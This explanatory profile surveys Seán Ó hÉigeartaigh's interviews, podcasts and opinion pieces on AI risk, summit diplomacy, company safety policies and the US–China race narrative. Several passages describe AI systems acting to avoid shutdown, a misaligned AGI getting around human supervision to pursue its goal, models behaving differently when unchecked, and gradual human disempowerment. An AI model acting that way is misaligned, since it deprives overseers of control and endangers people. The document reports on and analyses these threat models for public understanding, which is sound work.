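# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's media interviews and public communication on AI risk

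## Who Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is and where he has spoken about AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is an Irish researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks and governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a Cambridge research programme, and was the founding executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In 2026 the members of the European Union's scientific panel on AI nominated him as their chair. For more than a decade he has discussed AI publicly in magazine interviews, podcasts, radio programmes, opinion pieces and comments to reporters.

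### Five terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A collapse from which humanity could never recover would be existential even if some people survived, but a war that killed a hundred million people would not be if the survivors could rebuild. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave CSER's definition in a filmed interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a grant-making charity. It begins with "a risk or a threat that might wipe out humanity".

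Narrow AI is built for one task, such as chess, and cannot transfer its skill to other tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. This is hard because developers can usually reward only what they can measure. If a company trains a system to reduce the number of open customer complaints, the system may learn to close complaints without answering them, which lowers the number without helping the customers.

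### Posts at Oxford and Cambridge

Ó hÉigeartaigh came to AI from genome evolution, in which he has a doctorate from Trinity College Dublin. His work on AI dates from 2011, when he began running research programmes at Oxford. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge centre where he now works, records that he managed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology from 2011 to 2014. He also set up a partnership between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the insurer Amlin on modelling catastrophic risk. An OECD profile page, *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*, dates his time at the Future of Humanity Institute from 2011 to 2015.

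His Cambridge work overlapped with his time at Oxford by about two years, so he probably held both posts for a time. According to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he led the establishment of CSER with its founders from 2013 to 2015 and then led its major research projects until 2020. To set up the centre, he secured funding, recruited researchers and worked out a research plan with the founders. He returned as acting director from 2021 to 2023.

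In CSER's early years, he helped create the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Cambridge and Oxford, in 2015. He also helped create the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which took shape in 2015 and 2016 and included Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. ai@cam, a Cambridge AI initiative, credits him as a cofounder of the Leverhulme Centre.

His present programme, AI:FAR, belongs jointly to CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. It covers foresight (structured attempts to anticipate where a technology is going), risk, governance and ethics. Its focus is narrower than CSER's. *How Britain's oldest universities are trying to protect humanity from risky A.I* (Shead, 2020), a CNBC profile of CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and the Future of Humanity Institute, describes CSER as assessing biological weapons and pandemics alongside AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's job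 therefore covered several kinds of catastrophe when he gave interviews as head of CSER, but since then it has covered only AI.

He has spent fifteen years organising and doing research on how technologies might go wrong and how governments might respond, and reporters will find few people with longer experience in this area. He has not held posts building large AI models, so on purely technical questions an engineer at an AI company would have knowledge that he has to get second-hand.

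### Advice to governments and work with Chinese researchers

His newest advisory role, which is also the best documented, is on a European Commission scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026 in a press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and deals with general-purpose AI, the legal category that includes frontier models. Its members warn the Commission's AI Office of systemic risks, advise it on how to classify and evaluate models, and support the authorities that supervise the market. They serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew the term.

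The panel's members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës, of Belgium, as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in the field, is also a member, as are two of Ó hÉigeartaigh's Cambridge colleagues, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

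The post affects how to read his public statements from mid-2026 on. The experts sit in a personal capacity, so a remark he makes to a newspaper is his own and not the panel's. Each expert has also signed a declaration of confidentiality, so he may now know things about particular companies and incidents that he cannot mention, and outsiders can infer very little from his silence on a case.

The evidence for his earlier advisory work is weaker. The Centre for Science and Policy says he has advised the OECD, the United Nations, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body) and the British government "up to Ministerial level". The Singapore Conference on AI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), a speaker-style profile from April of that year, has almost identical wording, so the two pages amount to one source, which he or his office probably supplied. Other evidence supports the claims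 about the OECD and the Global Partnership. The OECD lists him in its Expert Group on AI Futures, and he sat on the steering committee of a Global Partnership subgroup that reported on AI and pandemic response in November 2020. The claims about the United Nations and ministers rest only on the general statement, which gives no dates or subjects.

According to the same biography, he leads several projects that build cooperation on AI governance with research leaders in China and other countries. He also co-chairs the International AI Governance Programme of the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), one of his papers, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, starts from the premise that the world will get the full benefit of AI only if countries cooperate on governance and ethical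 standards while leaving room for different cultural perspectives. It lists mistrust among the obstacles to this cooperation.

He knows Chinese researchers and institutions at first hand, which most Western commentators on rivalry between the United States and China do not. He has also put years into the idea that cooperation is possible, which gives him reasons to hope that it is and could bias his comments.

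### Documented appearances

His public communication ranges from long interviews to a single article written after a political event. David Hulme interviewed him for the magazine Vision, which published the interview in two parts in 2018, the first as *Artificial Intelligence* in the summer issue and the second that autumn. Both parts are also available in German, French and Spanish. The Templeton interview is part of the series "Stories of Impact", for which the journalist Richard Sergay also interviewed Huw Price, Catherine Rhodes and the astronomer Martin Rees. The London Futurists podcast episode *Human extinction* is about his article on what could cause human extinction, which Cambridge University Press published.

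Ó hÉigeartaigh has also written for general readers. *The AI Summit was a promising start*, on the University of Cambridge's website, gives his assessment of the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He also has an author page, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, on BBVA OpenMind, a site that publishes essays for a wide audience. The page probably dates from about 2016, because the Leverhulme Centre appears there as a "new" collaboration.

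| Date | Outlet or host | Format | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016 | BBVA OpenMind | Listed as an author | No particular event |
| Summer 2018 | Vision | Written interview, part one | Magazine issue |
| Autumn 2018 | Vision | Written interview, part two | Magazine issue |
| 2020 | *Nature Machine Intelligence* | Article with 22 co-authors | The journal's look back at AI in 2019 |
| While executive director of CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Filmed interview with transcript | "Stories of Impact" series |
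| After the summit of November 2023 | University of Cambridge website | Opinion piece | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | Conference profile | The conference |
| While programme director at the Leverhulme Centre | London Futurists | Podcast | His article on human extinction |

The table is incomplete. It has no row for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the *Irish Times*, the BBC or the *Guardian*, but he may have spoken to them in interviews that are not documented here. It also leaves out Shead's CNBC article, which is a profile of three institutes, not an interview with him.

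### Which appearances leave a text

An opinion piece is the strongest evidence of what he thinks, because he chose the argument and had time to correct the wording, though an editor may have written the headline. A magazine interview, such as the one in Vision, is the next strongest. The answers are his, but an interviewer chose the questions and someone may have shortened or tidied the replies before print. Quotations in news reports are much weaker evidence, because the reporter may have talked to him for half an hour and used two sentences, and readers can't tell what else he said.

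Recordings are harder to judge. Podcasts usually stay online, so anyone can check them, but the accompanying transcripts are often made by software. The transcript of the London Futurists episode gives the guest's name as "Sean O'Hagarty". Even in the Templeton transcript, which the charity published as a full version, he defines existential risk on behalf of the "Center for the Center of Existential Risk". These errors are harmless because readers can see what he meant. But readers couldn't tell from the text alone if a "not" was missing or a "could" had become a "would", and such an error could reverse his position on a contested question. Exact quotations from these transcripts need to be checked against the audio.

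Much of his radio work has no transcript. A programme may go out live, stay on the broadcaster's site for a while and then disappear, leaving perhaps a listing with a date and a topic. The record of his conference work is similarly incomplete. The Singapore page says who he is and what he works on, but not what he contributed there.

A search for the correct Irish spelling of his name will miss some of what he has said, because spellings vary. Hulme's *Vision Interview* (2018), the notice of the interview on CSER's site, gives "Sean O'Hegarty" as an English form, and other pages leave the accent off "Seán" or write the surname as one word.

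The surviving record therefore over-represents long, friendly interviews and items that his university had a reason to keep. CSER's site carries notices of the Vision interview and the CNBC profile, and the summit article is on Cambridge's site. Short, adversarial exchanges on air are the least likely to survive.

The sample can show that he made a point in print in 2018, and later texts can show that he repeated it or changed his mind. It is much weaker evidence that he never raised a subject, or that he first raised it in a given year, because he may have discussed it on a programme that nobody transcribed. When he talked to Hulme in 2018 about the abilities of "AI", he was describing that year's systems, so it would be unfair to test his remarks against the models of 2026.

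## What he says in long interviews

### Narrow and general AI

One of his earliest interviews on AI, for the news site RealClearTechnology, survives as a single passage in an undated notice from CSER. The notice names two other interviewees, the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Muehlhauser left the institute in 2015, so the interview is probably from that year or earlier.

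Ó hÉigeartaigh's example of narrow AI was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He said such systems are hard-coded, so they "cannot adapt to new tasks without significant rewriting". General intelligence, which he called a long-standing goal of the field, would mean algorithms that learn about their environment and adapt to many tasks.

This explanation makes learning the main difference between general and narrow AI. That fits Deep Blue, but a system can learn and still be narrow. Software that has learned to recognise tumours in scans, for example, can't play chess. He drew the line differently in his 2018 interview with Vision. He told David Hulme that machine learning had driven much of the past decade's progress because it let systems reach answers from data without being programmed specifically for the task, but that they still lacked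 the general reasoning and problem-solving that has let humans dominate their environment.

### What AI could do in 2018

Hulme began by asking for a short history of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the field began at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, where researchers set out to build machines that reason like people and expected a small team to achieve machine vision or translation within months. Progress over the next sixty years came in bursts and stalls. Hulme then quoted a warning about existential risk from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Bostrom meant AGI, not the systems of the day. "We're currently nowhere near that," he said. He thought AGI was very unlikely to arrive in under a decade, and said some experts expected it to take many decades.

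He worried about it anyway because of what human intelligence has done to other species and to the climate. He thought it imprudent to assume that creating something at least as intelligent as people would go well for them, and it might be very hard to reverse. The comparison shows that intelligence brings power over the environment others live in. Whether a machine would use that power badly depends on its goals and autonomy. He named both as things to think about early, but he didn't say how likely a mistake was.

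Later Hulme asked what would stop a machine from shutting down the power grid to preserve itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh said people would be able to override a bad decision for years and probably decades. He was more concerned that they might notice it too late, as in the 2010 stock market crash, when misbehaving algorithms wiped out a great deal of value before anyone could step in. He had already used trading software as an example in the Oxford Martin School's *How are humans going to become extinct?*, the text of a BBC story from April 2013, to show that computer systems can "manipulate the real world".

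He also told Hulme that AI systems could act to avoid being shut down only "in very simple game settings", and that the average person needn't lose sleep over it. This was reasonable in 2018 but is now out of date. In late 2026 AI agents plan and complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and his European panel has already had to discuss developers losing control of models. His forecast about overriding machines extends decades into the future, but he made it when systems could do little to solve problems creatively in pursuit of a goal.

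### Misuse, and what he hoped for

Most of the first part of the interview was about people misusing AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had recently co-written a report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered digital attacks, physical attacks and political manipulation. He said the authors had worried that readers would call it scaremongering, but that the reaction had been very positive.

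His most detailed example was email fraud. Ordinary phishing sends a crude message to huge numbers of people, most of whom ignore it. In spear phishing, the attacker studies one valuable target and writes a message that seems to come from someone the target trusts. Even security experts fall for these, but each attack takes skilled people a lot of time, which limits how many there are. He described how software could remove that limit. It would pick out targets by their wealth or employer, collect what they had posted online, and help write the message or imitate a familiar voice. Many more criminals could then carry out sophisticated attacks.

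He applied the same reasoning to propaganda. Advertisers already got more clicks for a hotel by showing extroverts a pool party and introverts a guest reading by the pool, and a political campaign could tailor its message to a voter's anxieties in the same way. He worried that corrections to fake videos of politicians might come too late, even if software could detect the fakes. He also feared that attackers using drones and other autonomous weapons would find it easier to kill people they never had to face, and that investigators would struggle to identify the attackers.

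These predictions have held up better than his remarks on AGI. In 2018 he said the technology was "getting to the point" of making one person's recorded message sound like another person, given enough samples. Cheap software can now do this from a short recording. Vision has since given the interview a new introduction and calls it "prescient", which is fair for the passages on fraud and fakery.

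His hopes in the second part, also in Vision, were mostly practical. He thought mature self-driving cars would probably crash much less often than human drivers, and automated diagnosis would make cancer care cheaper and faster. He also expected better climate models and more efficient power grids. But he wouldn't trust a system on accuracy alone. Hulme had quoted an AI director at the Alan Turing Institute who was content with about 95% reliability. Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined a diagnostic system that was right 99.9% of the time, against 99.2% for a human expert. He still wanted to know when the machine failed, because it might fail on different cases from the expert. For example, a system that had learned from British patients might misdiagnose people with darker skin in India or Brazil.

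### Scientists who regret what they built

Hulme opened the second part with Albert Einstein, who, he said, regretted that nuclear technology could no longer be taken back. He also mentioned Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who had seemed relaxed when Vision interviewed her but expressed concern in a later book. He asked at what point a scientist should speak up.

Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that scientists have a responsibility to think about where their research might lead. But he didn't think research should stop just because someone might misuse it. By that reasoning, he said, people would have given up electricity, which has plainly done more good than harm. He also thought it "probably a mistake to put all the responsibility on the scientific community", because funders, publishers, regulators and policymakers had roles too at different stages of a technology's development.

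Hulme asked when a scientist should speak, and most of the answer was about who else should share the responsibility. That is a sensible point about institutions, but it doesn't much help a researcher who has just found something dangerous and has to decide what to do.

The electricity comparison also has a limit, because people learned to use electricity safely through many separate accidents, none of which could have ended civilisation. The comparison is a good reply to somebody who wants to stop all AI research, but not to somebody who worries that a technology's first serious failure might be permanent. By 2025 he was raising that worry himself, telling London Futurists that with AGI "we need to get the first shot at it right", and that humanity didn't need to build it this decade or even this century.

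### Dublin, 2023

Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke at the Dublin Tech Summit on 31 May and 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. There he recorded an episode of the podcast *In Reality* with Eric Schurenberg, a former chief executive of Inc. and Fast Company. The episode's web page, New Thinking's *What Does Generative AI Mean for the Information Landscape?* (2023), lists the topics: generative AI and information, how to react to AI developers' own deep reservations, the lessons of the social media "debacle", and life with ever more capable AI. The page gives the publisher's description but no transcript, so it doesn't show what Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded.

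Schurenberg also moderated "Algorithms Against Humanity", a panel with him at the summit. CSER's announcement, *Dublin Tech Summit*, compares AI with social media, which went from a harmless way to keep in touch to a vehicle for misinformation "and even genocide". That may be close to his view, but it is publicity for the panel and not a statement by him.

Two trade reports quote him from the panel, and they leave rather different impressions. Just before it, AI scientists and technology executives had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In Business & Finance's *Threats, sustainability and human extinction* (2023), he calls extinction "a valid concern" because the stakes are high, and sees value in "a targeted pause" in frontier work while governance catches up. In a blog post about the summit by Globalization Partners, an employment company, he says the threat is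 hard to pin down. Researchers studying climate change can look at carbon dioxide levels, he says, but the claims about AI are "arguments rather than trends that we can see with confidence".

The two answers are compatible, because a person can think a danger deserves serious work and also think that nobody can measure it. But a reader of only one report would learn only half of his position.

He was more definite about jobs. He expected losses among graphic artists, digital analysts and customer service staff, and pointed out that call-centre work had lifted families in developing countries out of poverty. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, also on the panel, answered that carriage drivers had become taxi drivers when cars arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that people who had done the same job for 20 years could retrain so quickly. Richards's comparison is a good reply to that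 doubt only if AI spreads about as slowly as cars did.

### Where AI ranks among the causes of extinction

The London Futurists episode of April 2025 is about his article on human extinction, which reviews other people's research. In the article he gives no probabilities of his own, and the estimates he collects vary greatly in quality.

| Cause | Estimate he reports | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
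| All natural causes together | Extinction less likely than 1 in 870,000 per year | How long the genus *Homo* has survived |
| Asteroid more than 1 km wide | 1 in 120,000 for an impact in the coming century | Tracking of asteroids |
| Climate change | Very low direct risk of extinction, no figure | Climate research, with the worst cases little studied |
| Nuclear war | Unlikely to cause extinction directly, no figure | Models of nuclear winter, which disagree |
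| Engineered pathogens | From extremely low to 1 in 30 in the coming century | Expert judgement |
| AI that is not aligned with human goals | 1 in 10 in the coming century | The philosopher Toby Ord's judgement |

AI has the highest figure in the table and some of the weakest evidence. Asteroids leave craters and astronomers can count them, but there is no comparable record for AGI. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and AI makes up most of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh says it is reasonable to see some guesswork in such numbers. He also cites a survey of 2,778 authors of AI papers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. Because the wording made such a difference, many respondents probably didn't have a settled estimate.

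He does not rank AI first himself. According to the article, the greatest direct risk plausibly comes from technologies that nobody has developed yet. On the podcast, he explained that most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from things people have created since 1945, and that he thought it unlikely the next 80 years would bring nothing as dangerous. He said Ord was more optimistic that humanity would become wiser and govern itself better.

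He also explains in the article why it would be hard to kill everyone. People live in nearly every environment on Earth, and they can learn about a threat and respond to it. For most of the catastrophes in the review, he finds extinction more plausible from several disasters together than from one alone. For instance, a society that had just been through a nuclear war might not manage to deflect an asteroid.

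### How AI could cause a catastrophe

AGI is different, in his account, because it could work against people's attempts to respond. If a company built a system that planned better than any person and had a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, the system would have a reason to get around human supervision, which might stop it from reaching that goal. It might then alter the environment on a large scale, and people could die out because its goal gave no weight to their survival, even if it had no hatred of them. For this to happen, the system would need a great deal of capability and autonomy, and its developers must have failed both to align it and to contain it. He acknowledges in the article that many research leaders think the whole sequence highly unlikely.

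Other routes to harm depend on how people use AI. Armies could use it to fight more destructive wars or could escalate a crisis because of it, and AI could advance biology faster than people learn to govern the results. On the podcast he added that even aligned AI would put enormous power in somebody's hands. He also described "gradual disempowerment", in which institutions hand over one decision after another to AI until people have no real influence left, without any single moment of takeover being necessary.

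The hosts, Calum Chace and David Wood, asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI leads to disaster. He said there was "maybe a one in three chance that it all goes pear-shaped" if people build AGI. The transcript is automatically generated, but one of the hosts repeats the figure, so it is probably not a transcription error.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's one in three is conditional on AGI, whereas Ord's one in ten already allows for the possibility that nobody builds it this century. If Ó hÉigeartaigh gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 (an invented figure), his one in three would come to about 20% for the century. "Pear-shaped" is also vaguer than extinction. The host took it to mean that everyone dies, but the dangers Ó hÉigeartaigh listed next included military misuse, which many people could survive. He told the hosts that he might be a bit more worried about AI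 than Ord, which is a safer summary than comparing the two fractions.

### What changed between 2018 and 2025

His view of when AGI might arrive changed considerably. In 2018 he thought it very unlikely within a decade. In April 2025 he had a bet with another scholar, at roughly even odds, that AGI would not arrive by 2030, but he said he might no longer stand by it in a year. He relied on forecasts of 2040 to 2065, with a long tail beyond that, but was "reluctant to discount" the heads of AI companies, some of whom expected extremely powerful systems by 2026 or 2027. Other specialists have since given much earlier dates than his range. Reed (2026) reports that in a June 2026 podcast, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

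He took early dates more seriously partly because of measurements of AI progress. In Dublin he had said there was no equivalent of carbon dioxide levels for AI, but on the podcast he cited work by METR, an American evaluation group, showing that the length of task an AI system can complete was doubling about every seven months. He also wanted to track how much AI contributes to AI research, since progress could speed up once humans stop being the bottleneck. These trends are much more useful for estimating dates than for judging whether the outcome will be bad. That judgment still depends on arguments about alignment and politics, and he didn't expect experts to reach a consensus on it.

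It is harder to tell whether he came to see the danger as more severe. In 2013 he told the BBC that researchers were developing things that "could go wrong in a profound way", and in 2018 he gave no probability to compare with one in three. In 2025 he did say that recent progress had made big developments this century more likely than when Ord was writing.

Part of the technical problem had come to look easier to him. Researchers once feared that they would have to write complex human values into a machine by hand. Large language models, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, give plausible answers to moral dilemmas without anyone doing so. He thought people could align and control even superintelligence under careful conditions, perhaps with other AI systems monitoring it, though "possible isn't the same as certain". The models' plausible answers are grounds for hope but little more,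 because they show that a model can represent human values, not that it will act on them when nobody is checking.

He was gloomier about the people in charge. He thought governance had gone backwards since the Bletchley summit and feared that belief in a race with China would rule out the careful conditions he had in mind. He hoped, a little uneasily, that a smaller incident, such as a cyberattack or widespread fraud, would alarm governments into acting.

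Jobs were his most constant worry. In 2018 he advised people to ask whether software could take over their skills within 10 or 20 years. By 2025 he was saying that translation "has basically gone" as a sector, which was an exaggeration. He also said that one paralegal would soon do the work of ten. One host objected that cheaper legal services would create more demand for them.

When Hulme asked in 2018 whether humanity would survive the century, Ó hÉigeartaigh called himself "inherently an optimistic person" and said it would be hard to come in to work otherwise. Seven years later, he told the podcast "I don't feel all that optimistic at this moment" about the prospects for governing AI, but acknowledged that he might be too close to the subject.

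## What he says about summits, AI companies and the AI race

Ó hÉigeartaigh had been more hopeful about governments in November 2023. On 1 November, Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and published the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that 28 countries agreed to. These included the United States, China and Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Global AI safety summit publishes Bletchley Declaration* (2023). His *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), five paragraphs on CSER's website, came out the same day. A week later the university published his opinion piece on the summit, which covers much of the same ground in a sharper tone.

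### The Bletchley statement

He called the declaration "an important step forward" and found it "tremendously heartening" that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China shared these priorities. He took this as a sign that governments had more room to agree than people often think. But he said the test would be whether they cooperated on concrete governance. Signing a statement of concern doesn't oblige a government to inspect a model or hold one back.

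The countries had written that developers of frontier AI bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh said this responsibility falls mostly on rich technology companies, and also on the governments of the countries where they are based. On that reading, the American government is accountable for a large share of the risk, because most of the leading companies are in the United States.

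He welcomed the call for companies to explain how they would watch for harmful capabilities. Six companies had published safety policies the week before. He thought this was a good step but said the policies lacked key detail. He wanted outside oversight from academics, civil society and governments.

He agreed with the declaration that evaluation was important, but explained that nobody could yet do much of it well. He wrote that it is "exceptionally challenging" to establish safety guarantees for a system that can take many kinds of action in an open-ended environment. A tester can check a chess program against the rules of chess, but a system that browses the web, writes code and sends messages will meet situations the tester never thought of. He added that key aspects of alignment were still under-defined, which makes them hard to test for. He asked governments and companies to share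 resources with academic and civil society groups that could improve evaluation methods. His own programme is such a group, so he had an interest in the request, as would almost anyone else qualified to make it.

The declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. He pointed out that these problems affect a huge range of systems already in use, often at the expense of vulnerable people, and said that attention to frontier AI "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms". People who study catastrophic risk are often told that they distract from such harms, and he answered that complaint before anyone raised it. He didn't say how a regulator with a limited budget should divide its staff between frontier AI and these harms, which is usually where people start to disagree.

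### How six companies' policies scored

The remark about missing detail came from a review that Ó hÉigeartaigh had just carried out with 14 other people, including Lannquist. They compared the six companies' policies with the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which set out 42 practices in nine categories. The government published the document on 27 October 2023, and the companies released their policies the same day at its request.

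The 15 scorers included specialists in alignment, regulation, forecasting and the security of language models. They gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one if the policy "maybe" met it and none if it didn't, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people assigned and checked every score independently. The team then turned the totals into percentages and letter grades.

| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
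|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published capability scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy still unpublished |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, preventing misuse |

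Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy, which says in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would make the company add safeguards or pause. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, or that of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. All six met the practice of safety research, but the reviewers suspected this was because the government had worded it too vaguely.

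The reviewers' summary that no company met more than 82% of best practices may overstate how many the companies clearly met, because the percentage includes half marks for each "maybe". A policy could reach Anthropic's total of 69 points by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices (64%) or as many as 34.

A bigger limitation is that the team scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careless company with good writers might score higher than a careful one that wrote a short answer. Anthropic, for example, lost points for not describing how it collected and audited training data in general, apparently because it thought the government was asking about its users' data. Meta's grade also partly reflects its decision to release model weights, the numbers needed to run a trained model. Releasing weights makes it harder for the developer to monitor misuse but lets outside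 researchers study the model more freely, and people disagree about which matters more. The reviewers called their work rapid and published the scoring spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores.

### The opinion piece

In his piece for Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh used the results to argue that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation". The review gives this some support because it shows wide differences between companies and several gaps they all shared. It can't show that the companies would have stayed behind without a law, since they published their policies on the same day as the list.

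He wanted national regulators with the expertise and power to step in at every stage of development, as they do with new medicines. He saw President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and the EU's AI Act as useful first steps. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh now helps to enforce the AI Act, which has outlasted the order.

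The piece also includes his assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4. He said it could draft emails or help with code, but that without safeguards it could also explain how to build a bomb from household materials. He found it "perhaps not overly concerning at the moment", but he worried about how much it had improved on the previous version and what a few more such improvements would bring. Experts feared that later models might help with large cyberattacks or the design of chemical weapons, and developers sometimes discovered a model's abilities only months after releasing it. This is a sensible way to comment on a release, because he would soon have looked alarmist if he had called GPT-4 itself dangerous, and calling it harmless would have told readers nothing about its successors. His argument depends on the trend continuing, which it has.

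On the day of the declaration he had praised the breadth of agreement. In the opinion piece he noted that most of the world had been absent, and warned against a future in which a "club of wealthy countries" develops AI and everyone else has to live with the results. He was also more critical of the hosts, writing that the summit "risks being a flashy spectacle for a government on the wane", though he hoped it had laid a foundation.

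### What the later summits delivered

On 1 November he said he hoped the summit in South Korea would reach a consensus on international standards and monitoring, and settle which standards had to be international and which each country could choose for itself. In the opinion piece he extended the deadline to include the next summit, in France, and spoke of international "regulation".

The Seoul summit of May 2024 mainly produced promises from companies. Sixteen agreed to publish safety policies for frontier AI and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve had published one, including Meta and Amazon, which had the lowest scores in the 2023 review. That is real progress on the gap the reviewers had most wanted companies to close, but publishing is still voluntary, and eight of the twenty companies had not published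 a policy.

The subject shifted at the Paris summit in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* describes how dozens of governments and companies committed to open and sustainable AI in the public interest, but people who attended said little was in place to stop power over the technology from concentrating further. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam complains that the meetings have become a showcase for companies selling AI and have pushed academics aside. He considers Bletchley the serious one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about spectacle may describe the later summits better than the one he was writing about.

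Britain is now trying again to secure an international agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, but the disclosure and independent checks it would cover are close to the monitoring that Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped to get from Seoul three years earlier.

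### Why he calls the race a fiction

By 2025 he thought that belief in a race with China was one of the main obstacles to agreements of this kind. The AI race narrative is the claim that countries or companies are competing for advanced AI and that one of them must win. He has criticised it since at least 2018, when he wrote a paper on it with the philosopher Stephen Cave. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, cites that paper for the point that the narrative carries risks separate from those of an actual race. Officials who believe they are in a race will see safety checks as delays, and research groups will talk to each other less, even if the supposed rival isn't racing. The review concluded, however, that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself".

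Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long passage that is probably from it, since the argument and the key word, "fiction", are the same. According to the passage, the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and "in significant regards" still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. The passage describes the actual race to AGI as mostly between American companies.

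Much of the evidence about China appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. It draws on a forthcoming paper that she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into ordinary industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, but doesn't commit the country to a particular approach. Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state would need to do for a serious national attempt at AGI. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into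 OpenAI.

Other specialists have reached similar views. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass (2026) says that the race framework oversimplifies what the two countries want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though "yet" leaves open the possibility that this could change.

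Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true, and writes that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction." If the US government announces that it is racing for dominance and cuts safety rules to get there, Chinese officials will reasonably wonder what the Americans plan to do when they win. Those who want a Chinese AGI programme then have a stronger case against those who want caution. Once China responds, the Americans who predicted a race can say they were right.

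Liu gives one example of this. The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, recalled a Chinese participant pointing out that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark that Sacks retold later, but the participant was describing the mechanism that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

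### Lobbying in the name of China

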